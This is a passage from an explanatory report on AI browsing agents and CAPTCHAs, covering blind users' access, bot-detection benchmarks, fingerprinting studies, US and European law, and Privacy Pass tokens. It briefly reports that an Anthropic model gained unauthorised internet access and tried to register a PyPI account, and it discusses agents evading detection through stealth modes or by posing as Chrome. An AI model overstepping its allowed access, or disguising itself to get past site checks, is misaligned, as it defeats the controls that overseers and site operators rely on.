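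There is one first-hand account, in the AppleVis thread that Stephen started. On 5 August 2025 a user called Tara wrote that ChatGPT agent wouldn't click a CAPTCHA checkbox on audiogames.net. A cautious developer might want the agent to leave that check to the user, but the agent's own interface kept Tara from completing it. After taking over the agent's browser, Tara couldn't reach the checkbox with either of two leading screen readers, JAWS and NVDA, or with their tools for recognising text in images.

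This is a single forum post, and OpenAI has since replaced the product, so the fault may be gone. But others in the thread also found the take-over browser inaccessible, and one concluded that blind users would have to give the agent their login details. Another had already typed a username and password into the chat because VoiceOver, the iPhone's screen reader, couldn't reach the login fields. A hand-over that works only for sighted people can push blind users into giving the agent more authority than they wanted.

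If the agent ticks the box itself, a blind patient booking a doctor's appointment may not know that there was a check, or that the agent answered it in her name. She can't glance at the screen to spot an answer the agent invented on the symptom form, and if the agent stopped before the last "Confirm", she may learn only on arriving at the clinic that the booking was never completed. The agent can easily reduce some of these problems by telling her when it meets a check and reading the completed form back to her before submitting it. A confirmation email from the clinic would be better evidence, because she can read it with her own screen reader instead of relying on the agent's account.

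## What a passed check still tells the site

When the blind patient's agent ticks the box and books her appointment, the clinic learns less from the pass than it used to. *Explaining CAPTCHA* (Rijo, 2026) describes the test's original premise as economic. The task was easy for a person and hard for software, so registering accounts or copying pages at machine speed was expensive. A site could infer from a pass that someone had spent a little time and attention on that visit. An agent spends neither on the user's behalf, and agents are getting cheaper to run.

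### What sites protect

How much a site loses when an agent passes depends on what the site is protecting and whether the agent is helping one customer or is one of thousands run by one person.

| What the site protects | What the check should stop | One user's agent passes | Anyone's software can pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-ups | Fake accounts in bulk | One real customer joins | One person can open thousands of accounts |
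| Tickets and appointments | Touts and hoarders | One person gets one place | Touts can empty the stock in minutes |
| Votes and reviews | One person counting many times | One honest vote | The tally means nothing, and the site may not notice |
| Prices and articles | Rivals copying everything | One reader gets an answer, perhaps without seeing the adverts | Rivals can copy the whole catalogue |
| Logins | Attackers trying stolen passwords | The user reaches their own account | Attackers can try far more passwords |
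| Server load | Floods of automated requests | Roughly one visitor's load | Costs rise without new customers |

The third column is mostly harmless, but the site can't tell from a pass which column it belongs in. A ticket tout's first order looks the same as a disabled fan's only order. Votes are the most exposed because they usually require no payment or password. Logins are less exposed because an attacker who passes the check still needs the right password.

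Server load is the easiest of these to measure. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026) cites Cloudflare data showing that bots made 35.49% of web requests from July to September 2026, up from 30.13% a year earlier. The Next Web's figure of 57% also came from Cloudflare, so the two presumably count different kinds of request. Both are probably too low, because detection systems can count only traffic that identifies itself as automated or matches a known pattern (Fortune, 2026).

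Companies that sell checks argue that a check can be useful without stopping every program. hCaptcha (2026) says its CAPTCHAs still work partly because they slow attacks down and make them more expensive. This is a fair point about someone opening 10,000 accounts, because even a small cost per account adds up. But honest visitors have to spend the same time and effort on each check, and disabled visitors often have to spend much more.

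### How many agents the checks detect

In October 2026 the vendor Proof of Human published a benchmark in which three AI agents each made 20 attempts against several detection systems. hCaptcha detected 16%, 0% and 6% of the three agents' attempts, and Cloudflare Turnstile detected none. Google's reCAPTCHA v3, which gives each visitor a hidden score, detected 95%, 100% and 72%.

These samples are small. If a system catches none of 20 attempts, its true detection rate could still be about 15%. Some of the benchmark's percentages aren't multiples of 5%, as they would be with 20 attempts, so it must have left some attempts out of its calculations. Even so, the difference between Turnstile and reCAPTCHA v3 is much too large to be due to chance.

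The vendor also has an interest in the result. Proof of Human is the name of a detection product from Roundtable, so the two are probably the same business, and it gains customers when its competitors look weak. Roundtable's earlier *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents* ran 150 sessions against each of five systems and found detection rates from 33% to 87%, with Roundtable's own product ranked first. Only a third of those sessions used AI agents, and the rest used simple scripts and browser automation tools.

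Roundtable's earlier *Proof of Human. Creating the Invisible Turing Test for the Internet* also reached nearly the opposite conclusion about Google. It reported that reCAPTCHA v3 failed to detect agents that use real browsers, such as OpenAI's Operator. Google may have improved its system, or the later test may have used different agents. Each test's cut-off score could also matter, since a strict enough one would flag every agent but also many people. The earlier benchmark did not measure how often any system flagged a human, so a site can't choose a product from its detection rates alone.

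"Not detected" is also ambiguous, because Cloudflare may recognise an agent and let it in, as perhaps happened in July 2025. For hCaptcha, "detected" is ambiguous too. Roundtable counted a session as detected if hCaptcha showed a puzzle and the agent didn't solve it, but many agents refused to try. Those refusals raised hCaptcha's detection rate, although Roundtable thought most of these agents could easily have solved the puzzles.

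Academic tests also suggest that some agents can get past almost every defence. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) asked six agents to fill in a short form on each of nine test sites in early 2026. Each site had a different defence or combination of defences. Two agents, OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome, got past all nine. ChatGPT agent passed reCAPTCHA v3 but got stuck at Turnstile, the reverse of what the October benchmark suggested. No single ranking of these defences is a reliable guide for a site operator, because the order changes with the agent, the settings and the month.

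### Puzzles built around what models can't do

Some puzzles still stop strong models. In September 2026 Anthropic published a report on security incidents during its own testing. *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 model had gained unauthorised access to the internet and got stuck at a CAPTCHA when it tried to register an account on PyPI, an index of Python software.

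*Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a description of a transcript in which a model had to pick out the shape that didn't match the others. It reviewed the same images so many times that the challenge expired, and at one point it failed to recognise that the CAPTCHA had opened in a new window. This was one model on one site, and some of its trouble came more from managing time and windows than from seeing shapes. Still, the check delayed an agent that should not have been on the site.

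Schneier contrasts this with unofficial reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished all 48 levels of "I'm Not a Robot", a browser game made of mock CAPTCHAs, and concludes that it is hard to know what to believe. Both accounts could be true, because they concern different models and puzzles, and a model that can finish the game may still be too slow for a CAPTCHA that expires.

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs*, tried to find such weaknesses systematically. They first confirmed that older puzzles no longer work. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 picked out the right animal every time, and leading models solved 80 to 90% of "Bingo" puzzles, in which the visitor swaps two squares to complete a line. They then designed 27 new types of puzzle using features such as shadows, reflections, moving dots and jigsaw pieces. People solved 98.8% of the new puzzles, taking 31 seconds on average,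 while the best model, GPT-5.2, solved 5.9%.

The low score is partly a result of how the team chose the puzzles. It kept a type only if Gemini 3 Flash solved fewer than 30% of a trial batch and people solved more than 90%, so any type that passed would look hard for that model. But the gap between models and people was real when the team measured it. The other five models also did badly, which the filter didn't guarantee, and giving Gemini 3 Flash its largest reasoning allowance raised its score only from 0.6% to 3.2%.

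Liu and colleagues also argue that attacks on these puzzles would cost too much to be worthwhile. This is true of GPT-5.2, whose test run cost $3,122. Its scores on individual puzzle types are all multiples of 20%, which implies five attempts at each type and eight passes in total, or about $390 per pass. But Gemini 3 Flash's run cost $6.50 for 519 puzzles, and its scores work out to about 14 passes at less than 50 cents each, which a ticket tout could afford. A site would also have to limit failed attempts, and people who need several tries would run into the same limit.

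Such gaps probably don't last long. Several of the same researchers published the Bingo puzzle in a 2025 collection, and models were solving it reliably by early 2026. Among the new types, Claude Opus 4.5 had already solved three of five static jigsaws. Most of the new puzzles come from a program that can produce endless examples and check the answers automatically. This prevents a model from memorising the answers, but it also makes the program well suited to training models to solve the puzzles. A site that relies on puzzles should expect to keep replacing them.

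People also have to be able to solve each replacement. All 27 types rely on sight, and some require dragging. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that CAPTCHAs may burden disabled people disproportionately and leave alternatives to future work. The blind patient is worse off with a puzzle that stops every agent than with one that stops none, because she can't solve it herself and needs her agent to do it.

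### From puzzles to fingerprints

Fingerprinting identifies software without setting the visitor a task. It uses the traces a visit leaves, such as the browser's settings, the way it connects to the server, and how the visitor types, scrolls and moves the pointer. In *CAPTCHAs can still detect AI agents*, Agrawal, Rmus and Hardy argue for this approach on the grounds that AI systems now give the same answers as people on many tasks but arrive at them by measurably different processes. They work for Roundtable, which sells this kind of detection, but three academic studies from 2026 also support their argument.

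In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) had seven agents and 56 students book a flight, shop and post in a forum on a test site, then trained a classifier to tell them apart. They report its F1 score, which combines how many of each kind of visitor it finds with how often it is right, and is 1 if it makes no mistakes. The classifier scored 0.82 using browser settings alone and 0.999 using behaviour alone. On tasks it hadn't seen in training, it scored between 0.63 and 0.80 using behaviour alone, and at least 0.93 using both. Some of the errors on those tasks confused one agent with another, which matters less to a site than confusing an agent with a person.

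Without using behavioural data, Fayolle and colleagues correctly identified whether a visitor was human, or which tool it was, 99.3% of the time. Agents on remote computers were the easiest to recognise. Agents on the user's own machine were harder to distinguish from a person because they shared its network address and much of its browser's profile. Some agents offer "stealth" modes to avoid detection, but these often made them easier to detect, so an honest developer loses little by leaving them out.

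*Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5. The study ran six agents 30 times each and, using data from complete visits, distinguished them from people and ordinary crawlers with 100% accuracy. After only three requests, the F1 score was just over 0.6. In Wang and colleagues' test, the combined classifier needed about a minute of activity to reach its best performance. A site that has to decide as soon as a visitor arrives therefore gets a much less reliable answer than one that can wait.

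Agents that pass every commercial defence are easy to identify in a study partly because the researchers had an easier problem. Their classifiers chose from a short list of known agents, and there were few human visitors to confuse with those agents. Fayolle and colleagues' human visitors were the researchers themselves, on two laptops. A commercial product has to handle unfamiliar agents and millions of people on every sort of device. If it wrongly blocked even 0.1% of people, a site with a million human visitors a day would turn away 1,000 of them, so vendors have good reason to let doubtful visitors in.

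Wang and colleagues also tested two free Cloudflare tools for blocking AI bots. The tools fully blocked only one of the seven agents, Manus, probably because it identified itself. The other six completed their tasks.

This advantage may shrink too. Wang and colleagues found that current agents don't seem to be trying to look human, and expect detection to get harder if developers make them imitate people more closely. Developers of assistive agents have little reason to do this, but ticket touts do, so fingerprinting could eventually catch mainly the agents that aren't disguised as people.

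Even a perfect fingerprint could show the clinic only that the visitor is an agent, and perhaps which one, but not whether a patient sent it or how many appointments that patient already has. Edwards, of the detection company HUMAN, writes in *Measuring the AI-Driven Internet* (2026) that in 2025 AI systems began to buy things online, not just read about them. Automated activity at a checkout was once a warning sign, but it may now come from a customer's shopping agent.

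### Mistaking disabled people for agents

No published study appears to have measured how often fingerprinting misclassifies people who use assistive technology as software. Wang and colleagues describe their undergraduates as a narrow sample of internet users. Fayolle and colleagues mention earlier research that raised accessibility concerns about hidden checks, but did not test the question themselves.

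The risk is plausible because disabled people often leave some of the same traces that identified agents. Like screen reader users, the agents in Wang and colleagues' study produced no continuous mouse movement. Several agents entered text all at once, as dictation software can. They scrolled in jumps, as a screen reader does when its user skips to the next heading. Two stood out partly because their browsers seemed to display enlarged text, which many people with low vision need.

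A good classifier might still classify these people correctly. Someone using a screen reader presses real keys at irregular intervals, which no agent in the study did, and the classifier weighs dozens of features together. But it learns to recognize people from its training data, and if that data includes no screen reader users, nothing in it would lead the classifier to treat a motionless pointer as human.

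Vendors' published error rates don't show how often screen reader users are wrongly challenged. AIMultiple reports that DataDome, another detection company, gives a false-positive rate of under 0.01%, or fewer than one person shown a challenge for every 10,000 served. If one visitor in 1,000 used a screen reader and the system wrongly challenged one in 20 of them, this would add only 0.005 percentage points to the overall rate, so DataDome's figure could still be correct.

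An accessible challenge page also doesn't show that the system challenges the right people. Bacevicius and colleagues used AAA standards, the strictest level of WCAG, to redesign Cloudflare's pages. This should help disabled people who land on one, but we can't tell from it how many of them should never have been challenged. Outsiders would struggle to find out, because some fingerprinting runs entirely on the site's own server. In *Detecting Bot Detection*, Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann (2026) treat their count of sites that use bot detection as a minimum for this reason.

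The missing experiment would not be hard to run, because Wang and colleagues have published their test site, code and data. Another team could repeat the study with people who use screen readers, dictation, magnification or switches, and report the error rate for each group. Until someone does, a clinic that installs fingerprinting to block agents can't be sure that the patient could get in without her agent.

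## What law and site terms allow

One body of law lets website owners decide how software may use their sites, and another requires many of the same owners to serve disabled people. A clinic that blocks every agent may be within its rights under the first and still break its legal duty to a blind patient whose agent it turns away. Courts have developed the two almost entirely separately, and most of the cases so far are American.

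### Terms that ban automation

Many sites ban automated access in their terms of use, which customers accept when they open an account. An operator that catches a customer breaking the terms can close the account or sue. Suing a patient whose agent booked one appointment would be pointless because the clinic has lost almost nothing. The practical penalty is therefore a refused booking or a closed account.

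It isn't always clear that the patient agreed to the terms. American courts generally enforce terms that a site displayed clearly and the user accepted, but they often refuse to enforce terms behind a small link that users didn't have to click. If her agent clicked "I agree" and never mentioned it, she may be bound without knowing. The federal E-Sign Act of 2000 recognises contracts made through an "electronic agent" if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it acts for.

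A site may find it harder to enforce its terms against a developer that never accepted them, but it could instead argue that the developer induced customers to break their contracts. Terms can matter even when other claims fail. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that the data company hiQ Labs had probably not broken the federal anti-hacking law by copying public LinkedIn profiles. Later that year a trial judge found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement.

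### Amazon v. Perplexity

The leading case on agents concerns Comet, the Perplexity browser that the engineer with low vision used by voice. Its optional Assistant can shop on Amazon inside the customer's own account. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports that, before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not authorised to use the store. Browsers send a label called a "user-agent string" with each request. Perplexity declined to give the Assistant a distinctive one, which would have let Amazon recognise and block it. According to PPC Land's *Court blocks Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon's accounts*, Amazon alleged that Comet sent Google Chrome's label instead.

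Amazon sued in San Francisco in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1986 law against hacking, and California's equivalent. The CFAA is mainly a criminal law, but it also lets the owner of a computer sue anyone who intentionally accesses it without authorisation, obtains information and causes at least $5,000 of loss in a year.

Amazon argued that a customer's permission is not enough if the store has refused access. In its complaint against Perplexity, quoted in Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025), it said that a trespass by "code rather than a lockpick" is no less unlawful. The News/Media Alliance, a publishers' trade group, later supported Amazon in court, arguing that users can't pass on to a third party their right to enter a password-protected area once the owner has told that party to stay out.

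Perplexity accused Amazon of bullying and of wanting to suppress a rival product that would weaken Amazon's advertising and upselling. It compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in a customer's address at the checkout. Amazon replied that Perplexity itself had likened the Assistant to an efficient human shopper, who does much more than fill in an address.

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction (a temporary order while the case continues) against Perplexity. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that Chesney found "strong evidence" of a violation and ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems and destroy the Amazon data the agents had obtained. Chesney relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the Ninth Circuit held Power Ventures liable for using its customers' Facebook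 accounts, with their consent, to send promotional messages after Facebook told it to stop. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit paused Chesney's order before it took effect.

The appeal depended on how Comet works. EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the digital rights group filed jointly with Mozilla and others, divides Comet into three parts. The browser on the customer's computer requests pages from Amazon. The Assistant, on the same computer, reads the pages the browser displays. When the Assistant needs help with a task, it sends information about the page to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions. Perplexity's servers therefore never contact Amazon's.

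The Ninth Circuit agreed on 4 August 2026 and threw out the injunction. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) sets out the reasoning. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which the court read to mean a person, and the Assistant is a tool. Accessing a computer means entering it, and the customer enters Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help. Perplexity does not enter them by receiving screenshots and sending back instructions. California's statute defines access more broadly, but it also applies to the person who accesses the computer or causes the access, so that claim failed for the same reason.

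The panel distinguished *Power Ventures* because that company's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook without passing through a customer's machine. The CFAA carries criminal penalties, and *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) reports that the judges didn't want Amazon's theory to expose ordinary people to prosecution for using an agent. They were also unimpressed by Amazon's evidence of harm, which included the possibility that the Assistant would not choose the best price.

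Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint in the trial court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon now relies more on contract law than on hacking law, and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals judges something that its own servers contradicted. If that accusation concerns how requests reached Amazon, it bears on the fact on which the ruling was based.

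Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant, using a popup to tell customers that an unauthorised agent had broken the Conditions of Use they had agreed to. Amazon complained that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse can use passwords without seeing them. Amazon compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it thinks should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison fits a business that wants to sell other companies' goods better than it fits a blind customer who wants help using their own account.

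### What the ruling leaves open

Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that the decision was the first by a federal appeals court on agents and the CFAA. The ruling binds only courts in the western states, and in it the panel predicted who would probably win, based on the evidence then available. The panel wrote that it did "not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" and left contract and tort claims open. A footnote adds that Amazon may still regulate its customers' access through its terms of service.

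The most important limit for an assistive agent concerns where its browser runs. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) warns that agents face greater risk if they don't use the customer's computer as a relay. The blind patient's agent runs its browser on a remote computer, so its developer's machines contact the clinic's server. If the browser ran on her own laptop, the developer would have a much better defence, and she would notice no difference.

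The developer of a remote agent could still argue that a public booking page requires no authorisation. In hiQ's case, the Ninth Circuit compared a login to a gate that is either up or down, and reasoned that a public page has no gate. It is uncertain whether a CAPTCHA counts as a gate, because it is supposed to admit any human, whereas a login admits particular people. Federal prosecutors treated CAPTCHAs as a barrier in their 2010 hacking case against the operators of Wiseguy Tickets, who had used software to buy more than a million tickets. The defendants pleaded guilty, and no appeals court decided the point.

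Moving responsibility from the developer to the user also creates a legal risk for the user. The law professor Eric Goldman, in comments on McCarthy's article, asks whether Amazon could now bring its claims against Perplexity's customers instead. A hacking claim looks weak against someone who logs in to their own account with their own password. A contract claim is easier to make, and Goldman worries that people could incur serious liability just for not checking the terms of every site they visit.

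### Is answering a CAPTCHA circumvention?

Copyright law gives some sites another claim, for bypassing the check itself. Section 1201 of the US copyright statute, added in 1998, forbids circumventing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Circumventing includes acting to "avoid" or "bypass" the measure without the copyright owner's authority. A web page can be a copyrighted work, so a CAPTCHA in front of one can arguably be such a measure.

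A federal court in California accepted this argument in *Ticketmaster v. RMG Technologies* in 2007. RMG supplied software that ticket brokers used to get past Ticketmaster's CAPTCHA and buy tickets in bulk. The judge found that Ticketmaster would probably win its section 1201 claim and granted a preliminary injunction. In 2018 the same court let Ticketmaster pursue a similar claim against another group of bulk buyers, Prestige Entertainment. Neither ruling binds other courts, and both cases concerned bulk buying rather than a customer who wanted one ticket.

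Goldman points out that the RMG case fits poorly with the Perplexity ruling. The facts are unclear, but on Goldman's reading the brokers operated the software themselves, while RMG helped by relaying their requests through its network addresses. If the customer using a tool is the one acting, perhaps Ticketmaster should have sued the brokers. Or perhaps RMG did enough to be responsible, in which case an agent's developer might be responsible too. Goldman expects courts to look closely at what developers do, without a clear rule to guide them.

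The best argument for the agent is that answering a CAPTCHA correctly does not bypass it. In 2004 a New York federal court held that someone who entered a site with another person's password had not circumvented the password system, because they had used it in the ordinary way. The opposing argument is that a CAPTCHA is meant to be answered by a human, so a correct answer from software defeats its purpose. The court that considered RMG's software took a view closer to this one.

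Courts also disagree about whether section 1201 requires any connection to copyright infringement. The Federal Circuit required one in 2004, in a case about garage door openers. The Ninth Circuit refused to require one in 2010, when it held the maker of Glider liable for a program that played World of Warcraft for its owner and evaded the game's bot-detection software. Using an agent that disguises itself to avoid a site's detection is therefore legally riskier in the western states, which the Ninth Circuit covers, even if its user copies nothing.

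Section 1201 also forbids supplying tools for circumvention, but only those that are designed mainly for that purpose, have little other commercial use, or are marketed for it. A general browsing agent should fall outside all three categories, as long as its developer doesn't advertise that it solves CAPTCHAs. The developer could still face a claim over the circumvention itself. Statutory damages start at $200 per act, so a million answered checks could in theory cost $200 million.

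Every three years the Library of Congress grants exemptions from the ban in section 1201. One lets blind people remove protections from e-books that interfere with a screen reader, but it does not cover web forms. In October 2025 Reddit sued several data companies and Perplexity under section 1201 over large-scale copying, and in December Google brought a similar claim against one of those companies, SerpApi. A broad ruling in such a case could also apply to a patient's agent, because the statute makes no distinction based on the number of visits.

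### Tickets

The Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act of 2016, which Congress aimed at ticket touts, makes it illegal to circumvent a security measure that a ticket seller uses to enforce its purchase limits or keep its queue in order. It also forbids anyone who took part in the circumvention, or should have known about it, from selling tickets obtained that way. The act covers public events such as concerts and matches at venues that hold more than 200 people.

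The act is aimed at bulk buying. In the first cases under the act, in 2021, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused three New York brokers of using software and false accounts to buy more than 150,000 tickets. But the ban does not depend on the number of tickets. If a disabled fan's agent answers the CAPTCHA and buys two seats, it may have circumvented the CAPTCHA even though the purchase is within the four-ticket limit that the CAPTCHA protects.

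Only the FTC and state attorneys general can enforce the BOTS Act, and they have little reason to pursue that fan. They may have more reason to pursue a developer whose agent buys tickets for thousands of people. The safest course under the act is for the fan to complete the check themselves, if they can.

Disability law, by contrast, supports the buyer in the same purchase. Department of Justice rules require venues to sell wheelchair-accessible seats during the same hours and through the same channels as other seats. If those channels include a website with a puzzle that a disabled buyer can't solve, the venue has its own legal problem, whether or not the agent is allowed.

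### The duty to serve disabled customers

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) of 1990 requires businesses open to the public to give disabled people equal access to what they offer. A business must make reasonable changes to its policies when a disabled person needs them, unless a change would "fundamentally alter" the service. It must also provide "auxiliary aids and services" that someone needs to communicate effectively, unless they would fundamentally alter the service or be an undue burden.

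Congress wrote the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) before most businesses had websites, and appeals courts disagree about which sites it covers. In the Ninth Circuit, it covers a website only if the site is connected to a physical place. In 2015, the court rejected an ADA claim by Melissa Earll, a deaf woman who couldn't register as a seller on eBay because the company verified sellers through an automated telephone call. The court ruled that eBay's services weren't connected to a physical place. A shopper suing a purely online store there could face the same obstacle, but the blind patient would not, because the clinic has a physical location.

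The patient could also rely on the case of Guillermo Robles, a blind man who couldn't order a pizza through Domino's website or app. The Ninth Circuit held in 2019 that the ADA applied to the website and app because they gave customers access to Domino's restaurants. Domino's argued that Robles could order by phone instead. In 2021 the trial judge rejected that defence after evidence that Robles had waited on hold for more than 45 minutes, and ordered the company to make its website accessible. By the same reasoning, a clinic with an unusable CAPTCHA couldn't defend itself by pointing to its phone line if nobody answers the calls.

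### Could a site have to accept an agent?

No court in these cases decided whether a disabled customer may insist on using an agent. The Department of Justice's list of auxiliary aids includes screen reader software and "qualified readers", people who read printed material aloud. An agent that reads a page and types the patient's answers does some of what both do, and the statute also covers "other similar services and actions".

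The auxiliary-aid rule mainly concerns what a business must provide, but here the clinic has blocked an aid the patient already has. The rule lets a private business choose the method as long as it works. If the clinic offers a good phone line or a check that the patient can pass, it can probably refuse the agent under that rule. State and local governments have less freedom because they must give "primary consideration" to the aid that the disabled person asks for.

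The duty to change policies fits her case better. Businesses that ban animals must generally make an exception for a guide dog, even though they don't have to supply one. In 2001 the Supreme Court required the PGA Tour to let Casey Martin, a professional golfer with a circulatory disorder, ride in a cart despite its rule that players must walk. The Court considered the rule's purpose and Martin's individual circumstances, and concluded that the cart would not change the nature of the competition. By the same reasoning, a site that bans bots to stop people hoarding appointments might have to make an exception for a patient who wants a single appointment.

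There is also a precedent for insisting on particular software. In 2011 the Ninth Circuit upheld an order letting Stephanie Enyart, a legally blind law graduate, take the bar exam with a screen reader and a magnifier, although the examiners had offered other help. The decision relied on a rule that exams be given under conditions that best ensure the result reflects the candidate's ability. That rule doesn't cover booking pages. The court was also assessing familiar software whose behaviour the examiners could control.

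One serious objection a site may have is that an agent, unlike a cart or a screen reader, may invent an answer on a medical form. Another is that ticket touts could claim an exemption meant for disabled people's agents, just as they could claim hCaptcha's exemption from puzzles. These are strong reasons to demand identification or limit what an agent may do, but weaker reasons to ban agents completely, particularly where the site has no other accessible route.

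In its brief for Perplexity, EFF warned that Amazon's theory of the CFAA would let websites forbid password managers, screen readers and other accessibility features. But EFF did not claim that disability law entitles anyone to use an agent, and no court or regulator appears to have ruled on that claim.

A clinic shouldn't assume it can leave accessibility to the patient's agent. ADA rules don't let a business require a deaf customer to bring their own interpreter. An agent isn't an interpreter, but a site that told blind visitors to get an agent would similarly be shifting its own duty onto them.

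### European and British duties

The European Accessibility Act has applied since 28 June 2025. It covers listed products and services, including consumer banking, e-books and e-commerce, and exempts service businesses with fewer than ten staff and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €2 million. Health care isn't on the list, but the definition of e-commerce is broad and probably includes a private clinic that sells appointments to consumers online.

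The European Accessibility Act addresses human checks more directly than the ADA. It requires e-commerce sites to make their "identification, security and payment" functions accessible, and a CAPTCHA at checkout is very likely a security function. The act makes exceptions where compliance would impose a disproportionate burden or fundamentally alter the service.

The act's definition of assistive technology also covers software that compensates for an impairment, which is wide enough to include an agent. According to its preamble, web content should work reliably with many kinds of "user agents, including assistive technologies". This supports an argument that a site shouldn't break an assistive agent without good reason. It doesn't establish a right to send one, because the main duty is to make the site itself accessible.

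Britain's Equality Act 2010 may give the patient a better argument. It requires service providers to make reasonable adjustments to any "provision, criterion or practice" that puts disabled people at a substantial disadvantage, and to plan for those adjustments before anyone asks. A blanket ban on agents looks like such a practice. A court would still have to decide whether admitting the agent was reasonable, given the site's security and the other ways to get access.

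### Must the agent reveal that it is software?

California's bot disclosure law took effect in July 2019. It forbids using a bot to interact with a person online with the intent to mislead them about its artificial identity. The ban applies only if the purpose is to deceive the person about the content of the communication in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses that they are using a bot is not liable.

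California's law defines "person" to include companies, so a developer can't rely on the argument that a web form belongs to a clinic and not a human being. The purpose test gives better protection, because an agent that books an appointment its user really wants isn't deceiving the clinic about the content of the booking. Posting fake reviews to sell a product is much closer to what the law was meant to stop.

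Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required developers to ensure that a system intended to interact directly with people tells them that it is an AI, unless this is obvious. This rule covers the patient. The notice she receives must meet accessibility requirements, so her screen reader must be able to read it. A receptionist who chats with her agent or answers its call should be told as well.

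Article 50 probably doesn't require an agent to identify itself when it fills in a booking form, because a form is not a natural person. Staff may read the form later, but that is not direct interaction in the ordinary sense. Sites that want agents to identify themselves will therefore have to rely mostly on their terms or on technical means such as signed requests. Even if neither disclosure law applies, ticking "I'm not a robot" could support a claim for misrepresentation if the site relied on the answer and suffered a loss as a result.

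### What an assistive agent can rely on

In the western United States, a developer whose agent runs on the user's own computer and at the user's direction now has a good defence to a federal hacking claim. The patient can expect the clinic to offer her some effective way to book. But neither the developer nor the patient can yet insist that the clinic's website admit the agent, and the clinic can still ban such agents in its terms, subject to any exceptions disability law turns out to require.

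Three questions have no firm answer: whether the developer of a remote browser "accesses" the sites it visits, whether correctly answering a CAPTCHA can be circumvention when the user is entitled to the page, and whether allowing a disabled person's agent is a reasonable exception to a ban on bots. The argument for that exception would be easiest to win for a blind customer who could not pass the check, if the business had physical premises, left its phone line unanswered, and had refused an agent that openly identified itself. Her case would be much weaker if the agent had posed as Chrome.

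## Proving that a person stands behind the request

If a clinic no longer trusts puzzles, it can ask the visitor's browser for other evidence that a person is involved. Weaker schemes show only that someone passed an earlier check or owns a genuine phone. Stronger ones can show that two requests come from the same person without revealing who that person is. A site needs the stronger kind if it wants to admit an agent acting for one patient but refuse the fiftieth agent run by a single ticket tout.

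### Privacy Pass

Privacy Pass, which Alex Davidson and four colleagues published in 2018, turns one passed check into a batch of tokens for later ones. With ordinary vouchers, the issuer could write down who received each one and recognise it when it came back. Privacy Pass avoids this by having the issuer approve tokens that it can't see. With simple multiplication in place of the real mathematics, it works like this:

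1. The visitor passes a check, usually a CAPTCHA.
2. Her browser picks a random number as the token, say 7, and another to disguise it, say 3. It sends the issuer only the product, 21.
3. The issuer multiplies 21 by its secret key, say 5, and returns 105.
4. The browser divides 105 by 3 to remove the disguise. This leaves 35, which is the token times the key.
5. When a site later asks for a check, the browser presents 7 and 35. The issuer multiplies 7 by its key, gets 35, accepts the token and records it as spent.

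The browser repeats the middle steps for a whole batch, so solving one CAPTCHA gives it many tokens. The issuer saw 21 when it approved this token and sees 7 and 35 when the browser redeems it. In the real scheme, any token could have produced the same disguised number, so the issuer can't work out which visitor the token came from. The real scheme also uses points on an elliptic curve, because with ordinary numbers anyone could divide 35 by 7 and learn the key.

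An issuer could still identify visitors by using a different key for each one and later checking whose key fits. To prevent this, the issuer has to publish one key and prove with each batch that it used that key.

Sajka and the other W3C editors welcomed Privacy Pass because it greatly reduces the number of puzzles people face. But a visitor still has to pass the first puzzle to get the tokens that replace later ones, so a deaf-blind person who can't pass it gets none. The editors could only hope that issuers would add accessible ways to pass it.

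A token is no evidence that a person is at the browser now, and an agent may have passed the original check. The blind patient's tokens would also be stored in her own browser, so her agent, which works on a remote computer, couldn't use them.

### Tokens and keys that depend on hardware

Device-issued access tokens replace the CAPTCHA with a test of the hardware. Apple added a version called Private Access Tokens to its phones and computers in 2022. When a site asks for a token, Apple checks that the device is genuine, and an issuer then signs a disguised token much as in Privacy Pass. Apple learns which device asked but not which site it was visiting, while the site learns that Apple vouches for the device without learning which device it is.

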